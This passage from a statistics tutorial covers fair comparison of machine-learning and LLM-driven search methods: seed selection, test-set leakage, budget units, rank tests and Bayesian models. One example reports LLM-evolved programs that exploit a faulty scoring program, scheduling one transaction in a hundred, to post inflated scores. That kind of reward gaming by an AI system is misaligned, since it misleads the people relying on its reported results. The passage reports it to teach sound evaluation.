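(ν₀s₀² + νs²)/(ν₀ + ν),

where s₀² is a typical variance across the datasets and ν₀ measures how similar their variances are. Both come from the data. If the sample variances differ little more than chance would produce, ν₀ is large and the average stays close to s₀². If they differ greatly, ν₀ is small and each dataset mostly keeps its own estimate. The t statistic then has ν₀ + ν degrees of freedom, provided that the true variances follow the distribution the method assumes.

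In the running example, this gives s₀² = 1.7 and ν₀ = 3.9, so each dataset gains about four degrees of freedom. The table shows the effect on the five datasets with the smallest p-values.

| Dataset | Own SD | Moderated SD | Welch p | Moderated p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
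| 5 | 1.66 | 1.55 | 0.041 | 0.027 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still finds three wins, but they are now on datasets 1, 2 and 3 instead of 2, 3 and 4. The loss of dataset 4 is questionable because both methods score above 90% there, and scores near the maximum tend to vary less, so its small standard deviation may well be real. The typical variance could be allowed to depend on the average score, though ten datasets give little information for fitting that relationship.

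The gain is largest with the fewest runs. With four borrowed degrees of freedom, the gap a dataset needs to be significant when no other dataset is falls from 9.9 to 3.7 standard deviations with two runs per method, from 3.8 to 2.7 with three, and from 2.1 to 1.9 with five. Unlike Welch's test, this version assumes that A and B have equal variances within each dataset. It suits a large collection of similar datasets with two or three runs each. With only ten varied datasets, ν₀ is a rough estimate, and more runs are a safer way to gain power.

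## Comparing search methods fairly before testing them

Extra runs give a test more power, but they can't correct the bias in a comparison that favours one method from the start. It is easy to compare search methods unfairly. Hyperparameter searches, systems that build models automatically and language models that evolve programs all try many candidates and keep the best. Each complete search therefore yields one score, the maximum over all the candidates it tried.

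### What trying more candidates is worth

Suppose every candidate's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The table gives the average best score, in standard deviations above the distribution's mean.

| Candidates tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the best score | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 |

If search A tries five candidates and search B tries ten, B's best result averages 0.38 standard deviations higher (1.54 − 1.16), even though neither method searches better.

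Repeating both searches doesn't remove this advantage. From one search to the next, the best of five has a standard deviation of about 0.67 and the best of ten about 0.59, so the gap between their means is a standardised difference of about 0.6. In a one-sided Welch test at 0.05, B would be significantly better about 20% of the time with five searches per method, and almost 60% of the time with twenty. That result would be correct, since B's searches do have the higher mean, but the difference comes from B's larger budget and isn't evidence of a better search method.

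Ordinary hyperparameter tuning has the same problem. Researchers might try 50 settings for B on this dataset but only one for A, taken from an old paper. Training B five more times with the chosen settings does not repeat the search.

Whether the extra 0.38 is worth having depends on why the candidates' scores differ. If the candidates differ in quality and the scores measure quality exactly, the best of ten really is better than the best of five. If the candidates are equally good and only measurement noise separates them, the winner is merely the luckiest, and its lead disappears on new data. Most searches involve both. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e the standard deviation of the independent noise in each score, and κ the figure in the table for the number of candidates tried. If both are normally distributed, the winner's measured lead over the average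 candidate is, on average,

κ√(s² + e²),

and only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of it is real. With ten candidates and s = e = 1 point, the winner appears to be 2.2 points better than the average candidate but is only 1.1 points better. Noise that all the candidates share, such as an unusually easy test set, moves every score equally and doesn't count towards e.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply a model of this kind to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a fixed set of selection questions. After many rounds, they compared the final instruction's score on those questions with its accuracy on 600 others. With 16 selection questions, the selection score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high, depending on the model and task. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points too high. Testing the first and latest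 instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the bias in the reported gain on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### A benchmark won on the test set

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe how their own system, Orcetra, benefited from a selection bias and a larger budget. Orcetra is a 1,661-line program that tries standard models with random hyperparameters on a tabular dataset and keeps the best. They compared it with two established systems of the same kind, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, with a budget of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. A sign test, which uses only the numbers of wins and losses, gave a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ against FLAML and 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ against AutoGluon.

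Orcetra's lead held for both classification and regression, and also without repeated versions of the same dataset. Orcetra also beat FLAML easily in a separate comparison at 30 seconds. None of these checks could reveal the two errors that produced the lead.

Orcetra scored every candidate, typically several dozen, on the test data and reported the best score. FLAML and AutoGluon chose their models using the training data and used the test data once.

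Orcetra checked the time limit before starting each candidate but never interrupted one already running, so it could exceed the limit. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The machine also worked on four datasets at once, and every model tried to use all the machine's processor cores. Under this load, FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

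Zhang and Zhao corrected both errors and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra chose its model on validation data taken from the training set, refitted it on the full training set, and used the test data once. A separate process enforced the deadline, and each system had the same number of cores. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. FLAML's win rate was 28.0% and AutoGluon's was 27.3%. Head to head, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62 (p = 0.39), and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62 (p = 0.66).

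The original p-values were tiny because the errors favoured Orcetra across hundreds of datasets, and more datasets would have made the p-values even smaller. A sign test can show that one system wins more often than expected by chance, but it can't show why.

Zhang and Zhao found a third problem in their files. They had rerun the 131 regression datasets after adding a feature to Orcetra, and its wins appeared to rise from 70 to 91. But Orcetra's scores were identical on 117 of them. Its competitors had done worse, apparently because the machine was busier that day. Reusing a baseline's scores from an earlier session carries the same risk when the budget is a time limit.

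### How much each error mattered

To separate the causes, Zhang and Zhao scored one set of corrected searches on 104 datasets in two ways. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets when they picked each search's best model by test score, and on 32.7% when they picked it by validation score. Selecting on the test set therefore raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Refitting the chosen models on all the training data raised the win rate to 40.4%. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the 25-point fall to unequal compute.

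They measured the selection effect directly but inferred the rest of the explanation by elimination, and one of their own results fits that inference poorly. In the 30-second comparison, which ran one dataset at a time, Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time (30.0 and 31.3 seconds), yet Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. Unequal time can't explain much of that lead, and neither can a selection effect of about five points. The selection effect may have been larger in the original comparison than they measured, because the corrected searches tried a median of only 16 candidates, probably fewer than the original searches did.

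Zhang and Zhao found that the selection bias in accuracy was small. They compared the best test score in each search with the test score of the model that the validation data would have chosen. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. A common rule of thumb multiplies the standard error of one model's accuracy by √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates. For 80 candidates it gave 1.30 points, about five times too high, mainly because all the candidates were tested on the same examples and so shared much of the noise. The rule also estimates the gain over an average candidate, whereas Zhang and Zhao measured the gain over one already chosen using the validation data.

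The bias varied widely around the average, from zero on about two-thirds of the classification datasets to 3.25 points on one. Even a bias of 0.27 points could change many results, because Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor on these datasets had been only 0.10 points.

A bias of that size could distort a Welch test as much. On the most stable of the three BERT tasks described earlier, accuracy had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a bias of 0.27 points would be a standardised difference of 1.35. With five runs per method, a one-sided test at 0.05 would then produce a false win about 60% of the time.

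### Rankings that change with the budget

The result of a search comparison can depend on the budget, even when every system stays within the same one. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which use a language model to evolve programs. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same language model throughout. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for every combination of number of runs and iterations per run.

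The table gives their results for Cloudcast, a task about planning cheap data transfers. Scores are in thousandths, and higher is better.

| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last by average score per run but first by best score in 40 runs. AdaEvolve is the better choice for a single run, but EvoX may do better for someone who will launch 40 runs and keep the best, because its scores have a longer upper tail. Welch's test on single-run scores compares the methods only for single-run use. To compare them for best-of-40 use, each score has to be the best of 40 runs, so five scores per method would take 200 runs of each method. The last column has only one such score per system, so it is weak evidence that EvoX would come first again.

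The number of iterations per run matters too. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a tenth of the full budget into runs. EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Giving both systems the same split would favour whichever one it suited. It's fairer to tune the split for each method, but the tuning should use different runs from the test, since picking the best of many splits takes another maximum, which biases the score upward.

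Taking a maximum also tends to pick out mistakes in the scoring. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the best score of either other system. The program scheduled only one transaction in each workload of 100, and the scoring program did not detect the omission. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs with this fault. Such runs can distort averages too. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both of the faulty runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

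### Choosing the unit of the budget

Papers on program evolution often include a control in which the language model writes each program independently, with no earlier programs in its prompt. They usually give both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program uses more tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same IBM group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on the same five tasks. An evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent one between 4,000 and 6,000, an average ratio of about six.

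They then gave evolution and independent sampling equal numbers of tokens and removed programs that exploited faulty scoring. On 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution's best score was at most 5% above that of independent sampling, and on one of those it was slightly lower. It was 23% to 28% higher on the other three, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

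Token matching contributed less to this result than the paper's title suggests. After faulty programs were removed, evolution's score averaged 1.09 times that of independent sampling with equal numbers of programs, and 1.07 times with equal tokens. The largest single change came from checking the programs, which cut AdaEvolve's ratio on the transaction task from 5.06 to 1.02.

The small advantage doesn't necessarily generalize either. Oved and colleagues had enough independent programs to compare the two methods over only part of evolution's budget, and evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. When they repeated three of the tasks with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30.

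In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found clearer gains from some kinds of search. They gave each method 600,000 tokens on each of 40 programming-contest problems and scored the final programs on hidden test cases. The table gives the results for three of the methods.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent programs | 96 | 1,426 |
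| Their version of ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated revision, with fresh starts | 54 | 1,560 |

In the third method, the model revises a program several times in response to its test results, then starts again from the problem statement. This method gained 133 points over independent sampling with the same budget. ShinkaEvolve puts several earlier programs in each prompt, so it had too few tokens left to test many new ones. Xu and colleagues also found that it gained less from each program it tested.

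Tokens are a sensible unit when the language model uses most of the resources. If each candidate needs an hour of training before it can be scored, the number of evaluations matters more. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) gave every search the same cap on evaluations and compared searches that always edit the best version found so far with searches that return to the original version every time. They scored each search's final version once, on data the search had never used. They ran ten complete searches for each combination of method and task, and they name the search as the unit of replication. Editing the best version raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points over seven tasks. Most of those tasks involved hidden rules that a search could learn only from feedback, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

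This design provides the independent, comparable scores that Welch's test requires, ten per method. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, also repeats the whole search, running ten searches of 64 proposed programs for each of seven configurations. The practice seems uncommon. In an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, Yang and Shi found none that ran, on an equal budget, either a random search or a search that kept restarting from the original version.

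### A better program or a better search method

"This program is better" and "the method that found it is better" are different claims, and testing them requires repeating different things. Colas and colleagues, for example, used one-sided t-tests to test evolved programs. In their simulation, ten agents combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam, and a program decides which discoveries the agents share and with whom. The score is the number of different elements the group discovers. Each of the five independent searches produced one best program, and all five beat every baseline, scoring on average 33% higher than the strongest one.

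The error bars in that comparison come from 30 simulations of each finished program, so the tests seem to treat the program as fixed and the simulation as the unit of replication. That is right for the claim that these five programs outperform the baselines, but it is not enough for a claim about the search. A search could find a good program by rare luck, and that program would still pass the same test. Running it another 1,000 times would only confirm that the program is good.

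For a claim about the search method, each complete search counts as one sample, and Colas and colleagues ran five. All five found a program better than every baseline, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each search were equally likely to succeed or fail. This is reasonable evidence that the method usually beats these baselines.

It is not evidence that evolution beats other ways of searching. For that comparison, they also ran five searches in which the language model kept writing new programs without building on its earlier ones. Across both kinds of search, the best programs were between 21% and 38% better than the strongest baseline. The paper plots the two sets of searches but doesn't test the difference between them. A Welch test would use one score from each search, giving five scores for each kind.

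Each search chose its winning program by its average score over 30 simulations, so luck probably inflated the programs' scores slightly. But luck can't explain most of a 33% gain. The programs also kept an advantage of 12% to 49% in settings the searches had never used, such as larger groups or a restricted set of elements.

In another experiment, Colas and colleagues avoided this bias altogether. To test whether good programs depend on choosing what to share, they ranked programs by their scores on 15 simulations and tested the best 100 on 15 others. These programs led groups to an average of 88 discoveries with their normal choices, and 67 when the same agents shared random content at the same times. Splitting the simulations takes no extra compute, and the luck that helped a program into the top 100 doesn't carry over to the second set.

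### Choosing seeds after seeing the scores

A researcher who trains method B with ten seeds and reports the best three has searched over seeds as candidates. If the scores are normally distributed, the best three of ten average 1.07 standard deviations above B's true mean. They also tend to be closer together than three random runs would be, so the standard error is too small.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, simulated this with real results. They had fine-tuned an image classifier with 500 seeds at each of five privacy settings, one of which was ordinary training. For each setting, they drew ten runs at random and called the best three the "new method". Three other runs, drawn at random from the same 500, served as the baseline. The two methods were identical, so any declared improvement was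 false. They repeated this 1,000 times and applied two rules.

| Rule for declaring an improvement | False improvements per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| The new mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the old mean plus its standard deviation | 345 to 402 |
| A paired t-test gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05 | 141 to 191 |

The ranges cover the five privacy settings, and ordinary training had the lowest figure for both rules. Without seed selection, Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 significant results per 1,000. In a two-sided test, only about 25 of those would favour the new method, so selecting seeds multiplied the number of false improvements from the t-test by roughly six to eight.

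The paired t-test did better than the standard-deviation rule largely because, with three pairs, it requires t to exceed 4.30. That high threshold would also make it miss many real improvements. A one-sided Welch test at 0.05 with three runs per method requires a t of only 2.1 to 2.9, so selected seeds would probably produce false positives more often than with the paired test.

Researchers can select favorable seeds without being dishonest. A researcher may assume that a bad run of B has a bug and restart it with a new seed, but keep A's bad runs because nobody is looking for bugs in the baseline. Choosing the seeds before training and reporting every run protects against this. If some runs have to be discarded, for example because a machine crashed, the same rule should apply to both methods and should not depend on the score.

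## Counting wins per dataset or giving one verdict over all datasets

A researcher with comparable scores for methods A and B on ten datasets can analyse them in two ways. Running a Welch test on each dataset and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a list of the datasets on which B wins, which has three entries in the running example. A single test over all ten datasets gives one verdict on whether B tends to beat A on datasets like these.

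For a single verdict over all datasets, the dataset is the unit of replication, and each one contributes one number, the gap between B's mean and A's. Overlapping training sets distort a t-test on cross-validation scores, but Demšar points out that they aren't a problem here, because the test doesn't use the variance within a dataset. He requires only that each score be a reliable estimate. With few runs the gaps are noisier, which mainly reduces the test's power.

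### Three tests on the running example

**The sign test** counts wins. B has the higher mean on eight of the ten datasets, which are the ones with a one-sided p-value below 0.5. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of eight or more wins for B would be

(45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.055,

so the result just misses significance. The test ignores the size of each gap, so it works even when the datasets use different metrics, but it needs near unanimity. For a two-sided test at 0.05, B would have to win on nine of ten. Demšar's table of critical values seems to use a normal approximation and is sometimes slightly lenient. It accepts 11 wins out of 14, for which the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

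**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test** also uses the order of the gaps by absolute size, ranking them from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. A's two wins, by 0.5 and 1.2 points, have ranks 3 and 4, so A's ranks add up to 7 out of 55. If each rank were equally likely to go to either method, A would get 7 or less in 19 of the 1,024 possible assignments, so the one-sided p-value is 0.019. Demšar recommends this test for comparing two methods. It assumes that the gaps are independent and come from a symmetric distribution. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues warn in *Time for a Change* (2016) that the test's error rate is wrong when the distribution is asymmetric, and that researchers don't usually check for symmetry.

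**The paired t-test** compares the average gap, 1.47 points, with its standard error of 0.56. This gives t = 2.6 with 9 degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Demšar advises against this test for most collections of datasets. A point on one dataset may not be worth the same as a point on another, and one extreme dataset can distort the result. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test also needs the gaps to be normally distributed, and there are too few gaps to confirm that they are.

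The tests also measure different things. Suppose B loses to A by 0.1 points on seven datasets and wins by 5 points on three. B's average gain is 1.43 points, but A wins on more datasets, and the rank sums are almost equal (27 for B and 28 for A). A researcher has to decide which of these matters before choosing a test.

### The case against counting significant wins

Some papers compare methods by counting only the statistically significant wins, on the grounds that the others may be due to chance. Demšar surveyed papers from the 1999 to 2003 editions of a leading machine-learning conference and found this practice in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers each year.

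He objects with a thought experiment in which one algorithm beats another on every one of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could plausibly explain any single win but not all 1,000, yet the number of significant wins is zero. Counting only significant wins discards the direction of every result that misses the threshold, even though those directions are also evidence.

The running example shows how much the sign test's result depends on the threshold for counting a win. In the table, a method wins a dataset only if the one-sided p-value in its favour is below the threshold, and the sign test uses only these wins.

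| Threshold | Wins for B | Wins for A | One-sided sign test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.055 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

This is a decisive objection to using the number of significant wins to measure general superiority. It is a much weaker objection to listing the wins, since the list is meant for people choosing a method for one particular dataset.

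Demšar also thinks that procedures that control the false discovery rate are less suitable for evaluating learning algorithms, because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable. But choosing 0.05 as a significance threshold is the same kind of decision.

### What one verdict can hide

*An Adaptive and Near Parameter-free Evolutionary Computation Approach Towards True Automation* (Evans, Xue and Zhang, 2020) modifies TPOT, a program that evolves machine-learning pipelines, so that it adjusts its own search settings. Evans, Xue and Zhang compared the modified version with TPOT's default settings using one Wilcoxon test over all the datasets. The p-value was 0.12, and they concluded that the two versions perform equivalently.

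Evans and colleagues' results table lists scores from 0 to 100 on 34 datasets. The new version did better than the default version on 12 and worse on 22. On one dataset it scored 98.8 and the default scored 77.6, while on another it scored 59.6 and the default scored 96.8. They note that the large differences go both ways and seem to cancel out, but that doesn't help someone whose data resemble the second dataset. The non-significant result also doesn't establish that the two versions are equivalent on average, because the study set no equivalence margin.

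They avoided separate tests on each dataset because repeated testing produces too many false positives, but a correction for multiple tests solves that problem. Each score was an average over ten cross-validation folds, so some of the gaps between methods may be noise. A corrected test on each dataset would have helped to distinguish those gaps from real differences.

### Comparing more than two methods

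With several methods, the usual starting point is the **Friedman test**. It ranks the k methods on each of N datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. If R_j is the average rank of method j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

When the k methods are equivalent, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two methods, the test amounts to a two-sided sign test.

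Demšar applies the Friedman test to four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. One version used default settings and the others tuned one or both of two settings. The average ranks were 3.14 for the default version and 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 for the tuned ones, which gives χ² = 9.28 and a p-value of about 0.03. So the versions differ, but the test doesn't identify which ones.

The Nemenyi test, a follow-up test that compares every pair, finds no significant differences here, because average ranks must differ by at least 1.25 and the largest difference is 1.18. When only the three tuned versions are compared with the default one, Holm's correction leaves two significant improvements. A researcher who only wants to know whether new methods beat a baseline should leave out the other comparisons, because correcting for them makes real improvements harder to detect.

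A stranger defect of follow-up tests on average ranks is that the comparison of A with B depends on the other methods in the study. Suppose a study compares five methods on 20 datasets. A ranks first and B second on ten datasets, and B ranks first and A last on the other ten. B's average rank is then 1.5 and A's is 3.0. This difference exceeds the Nemenyi test's threshold of 1.36, so the test declares B better, although each method beats the other on ten datasets. Without the other three methods, both would have an average rank of 1.5.

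In *Weighted Sampling for Combined Model Selection and Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sarigiannis, Parnell and Pozidis (2019) recommend the Friedman test followed by a Wilcoxon test on each pair of methods. They correct the pairwise p-values with Finner's procedure, which they describe as powerful and simple.

### What researchers do in practice

Sarigiannis and colleagues also reviewed how papers on automated machine learning compare methods, and found almost no agreement. They cite five papers that compared methods on each dataset separately. Three of these used a significance test, each a different one, and only one clearly corrected for the number of tests. They cite four papers that compared methods over a whole collection of datasets, and none of them tested the difference. One of the four averaged squared errors over datasets, so the datasets with the largest errors would dominate. Because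 one paper appears in both groups, the review covers only eight papers, which is too few to show how common each practice is.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a much larger study, gives one verdict over all datasets. It compares 11 models in 27 configurations on 142 tabular datasets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Three of the models are foundation models, which are already trained on many tables and predict from a new one without further training. The datasets use three metrics, so the study rescales the errors on each dataset from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst. The Friedman test gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁷³, and Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction found significant differences in 260 of the 351 pairs of configurations.

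The study then repeats this analysis within 11 overlapping groups of datasets, because the overall ranking may not hold for a particular kind of data. A foundation model called TabICLv2 had the best average rank on datasets with random training and test splits, but a tuned neural network ranked best on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. Only 18 datasets required predictions for entirely new groups, such as hospitals absent from the training data, and on those datasets only 18 of the 351 pairs of methods differed significantly.

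*Beyond IID* also uses regression to find which properties of a dataset predict the rank of the best foundation model. Having more than 100,000 training rows worsened that rank by about eight places out of 28, and having to predict for new groups worsened it by about six. With 142 datasets, this is more useful than a list of wins because it gives someone with a new dataset a reason to expect the foundation model to rank well or poorly.

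The study also reports that foundation models significantly beat the others on half of the individual datasets. This figure deserves more caution than the overall ranking because most of the underlying tests treat repeated cross-validation splits as independent observations, which probably produces too many significant differences. Since the foundation models are finished models, none of these results shows that one way of pretraining is better than another.

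### Few, hand-picked or duplicated datasets

With four datasets, neither the sign test nor the Wilcoxon test can reach one-sided significance at 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. With five datasets it is 1/32, so B has to win on all five to reach significance. A Welch test on a single dataset has no such limit, because its sample size is the number of runs. A study with three or four datasets can therefore show which datasets B is better on, but it provides little basis for a general verdict.

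A test over datasets also treats them as a random sample from some population, which benchmark collections seldom are. If researchers choose datasets on which methods like B usually do well, the verdict applies only to datasets chosen in that way. Adding more of them makes the p-value smaller without making the sample more representative, as in the biased comparison in the last section, where hundreds of datasets gave tiny p-values. A list of wins is less affected by this selection because each entry is a claim about one named dataset. Choosing all the datasets before running B helps in both cases.

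Including near-duplicate datasets counts the same evidence more than once. If datasets 1, 2 and 3 of the running example were versions of one dataset, replacing their three gaps with the average would leave eight independent datasets, of which B wins six. The one-sided p-value would rise from 0.055 to 0.145 for the sign test and from 0.019 to 0.074 for the Wilcoxon test. Duplicates are easy to miss when collections reuse each other's datasets. *Beyond IID* examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, and duplication was one of the main reasons for rejecting the rest.

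Some benchmarks have the overlap by design. Dror and colleagues examine a comparison of review classifiers with 12 results, each from training on one kind of product and testing on another. There were only four kinds of product, so each test set appears in three results.

### A lower bound on the number of real gains

Replicability analysis, which Dror and colleagues recommend, is a middle option between listing the wins per dataset and giving one verdict over all datasets. It supports claims such as "B is better on at least three of these ten datasets", with 95% confidence.

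For each number u, the null hypothesis is that B is truly better on fewer than u of the N datasets. The test sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values, because even if those are all real gains, there must be at least one more among the rest. It then checks whether the remaining p-values contain evidence of a gain. Let p(i) be the i-th smallest. There are two ways to combine them:

- **Bonferroni:** the combined p-value is (N − u + 1) × p(u). This is valid under any dependence between the datasets' tests.
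- **Fisher:** add up −2 ln p(i) for i from u to N, and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. This requires independent tests but is often more powerful.

Starting from u = 1, the researcher raises u until a combined p-value exceeds 0.05. The last u that passed is the lower bound.

In the running example, the Bonferroni version gives 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 for u = 1 and 9 × 0.011 = 0.099 for u = 2, so the bound is one dataset. This version always gives the same number as Holm's procedure. Fisher's version gives about 0.010 for u = 3 and 0.055 for u = 4, so B is better on at least three datasets. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also finds three and identifies them, which Fisher's bound doesn't, but it limits only the average share of false wins.

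The gain can be larger when the evidence is weak on many datasets. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with p-values of 0.005, 0.038 and five between 0.08 and 0.17. Only the smallest survives Holm's correction, but Fisher's version shows that Mate is better on at least five of the seven. These tests resampled sentences, so the result applies to the two trained programs, not to the methods that trained them.

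Fisher's version depends on the tests being independent. In simulations with 100 datasets and no real differences, its bound was too high in 2% of repetitions when the tests were independent. This rose to 23% when about two-thirds of the tests were positively correlated within two groups, while the Bonferroni version stayed below 5%.

The p-values must also be one-sided. Dror and colleagues applied the analysis to two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, and, using Holm's procedure, reported that the newer program was better on six of them. Their table shows that it was less accurate on three of those six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), apparently because the p-values were two-sided. Their bound of 16 languages for the same comparison probably counts both gains and losses too.

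### Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar himself, argue for replacing significance tests with Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis updates a prior distribution over the possible differences with the data, so it gives probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. They also set an equivalence margin, which they call a region of practical equivalence, and suggest one percentage point in either direction for classification accuracy.

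The simplest version is a Bayesian sign test. With a one-point region, the running example has six practical gains for B, three near-ties and one practical loss. The prior adds half an imaginary near-tie. The estimated shares of similar datasets are then 6/10.5 = 57% with a practical gain, 33% with a near-tie and 10% with a practical loss. Like the ordinary sign test, it assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one population. It also treats each observed gap as exact, although when a gap of 1.3 points is measured with five runs, the true gap may be below one point.

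Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on 54 datasets. They ran a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets on each dataset and found 19 significant differences, without adjusting for the number of tests. A Bayesian analysis that required a 95% probability found practical differences on 14 datasets and practical equivalence on seven, and left 33 undecided.

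Over all 54 datasets, the ordinary Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ in AODE's favour. The Bayesian version was less conclusive, giving a 90% probability that AODE is practically better and a 10% probability that the two are practically equivalent. The Wilcoxon result is strong evidence of a difference, but much of that difference may be too small to matter.

With enough datasets, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) reports simulations with 50 datasets and two practically equivalent classifiers, in which the signed-rank test rejected equality about 25% of the time. These rejections are technically correct, because the true difference was not exactly zero. The paper's hierarchical model assigned a higher probability to practical equivalence as the number of datasets grew.

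### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the gain on each dataset and the distribution of gains over datasets. It assumes that the true gains come from a common distribution and that each observed gain is a noisy measurement of the true gain on that dataset. Benavoli and colleagues use a Student t distribution for the true gains so that a few unusual datasets don't distort the estimates for the rest.

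A simplified version with normal distributions shows how this works. In the running example, the ten observed gaps have a variance of 3.16. The average squared standard error of a gap is 1.11, so run-to-run noise accounts for about a third of that variance. The remaining 2.05 estimates how much the true gains vary, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The model then moves each observed gap towards the overall average:

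estimated gain = average + w × (observed gap − average), where w = 2.05/(2.05 + squared standard error).

Dataset 1 has noisy scores, so its gap of 4.0 points shrinks to 2.6. Dataset 10's loss of 1.2 points shrinks to 0.2. Dataset 8 has very stable scores, so its gap hardly changes, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the true gains are normally distributed with a mean of 1.47 and a standard deviation of 1.4, B would be worse than A on about 15% of similar datasets. Neither a list of wins nor a single p-value provides that figure, which is rough because it is based on only ten datasets.

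Shrinkage relies on the assumption that the effects on all datasets come from a common distribution. If B helps on images and hurts on text, moving the estimates for the text datasets towards the overall average hides the harm. Using a separate average for each kind of data would be better if there are enough datasets to estimate it.

The same variances show that the two questions need different experiments. Suppose a researcher can run each method 50 times in total. Five runs on each of ten datasets give the average gain a standard error of 0.56 points. One run on each of 50 datasets would reduce it to about 0.39, because the sample would include more datasets. But Welch's test can't be computed on a dataset with only one run per method.

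### Intervals for an aggregate score

Reinforcement-learning papers often report one aggregate score over a fixed set of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposes measuring the uncertainty of this score with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each task and recomputes the score. With few runs per task, this is more useful than bootstrapping a single task because it pools the tasks, but the paper found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per task.

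The procedure never resamples the tasks, so its interval shows how much the aggregate score would change if someone repeated the runs on the same tasks, not on new ones. In the running example, such a 95% interval for B's average gain would be about 0.9 to 2.1 points, while treating the ten datasets as a sample gives 0.2 to 2.7. The narrower interval is right for a benchmark that matters in itself, but too narrow for a claim about datasets in general.

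The choice of aggregate also matters. A common one is the interquartile mean, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) defines as the average of the middle 50% of runs, pooled over seeds and tasks. This limits the influence of extreme runs, but it can also remove whole tasks. In the running example, the highest quarter of either method's 50 scores includes every run on datasets 4 and 8, and the lowest quarter includes every run on datasets 5 and 6. The interquartile mean would leave out all four datasets, so B's scores on dataset 6 could drop sharply without changing the aggregate.
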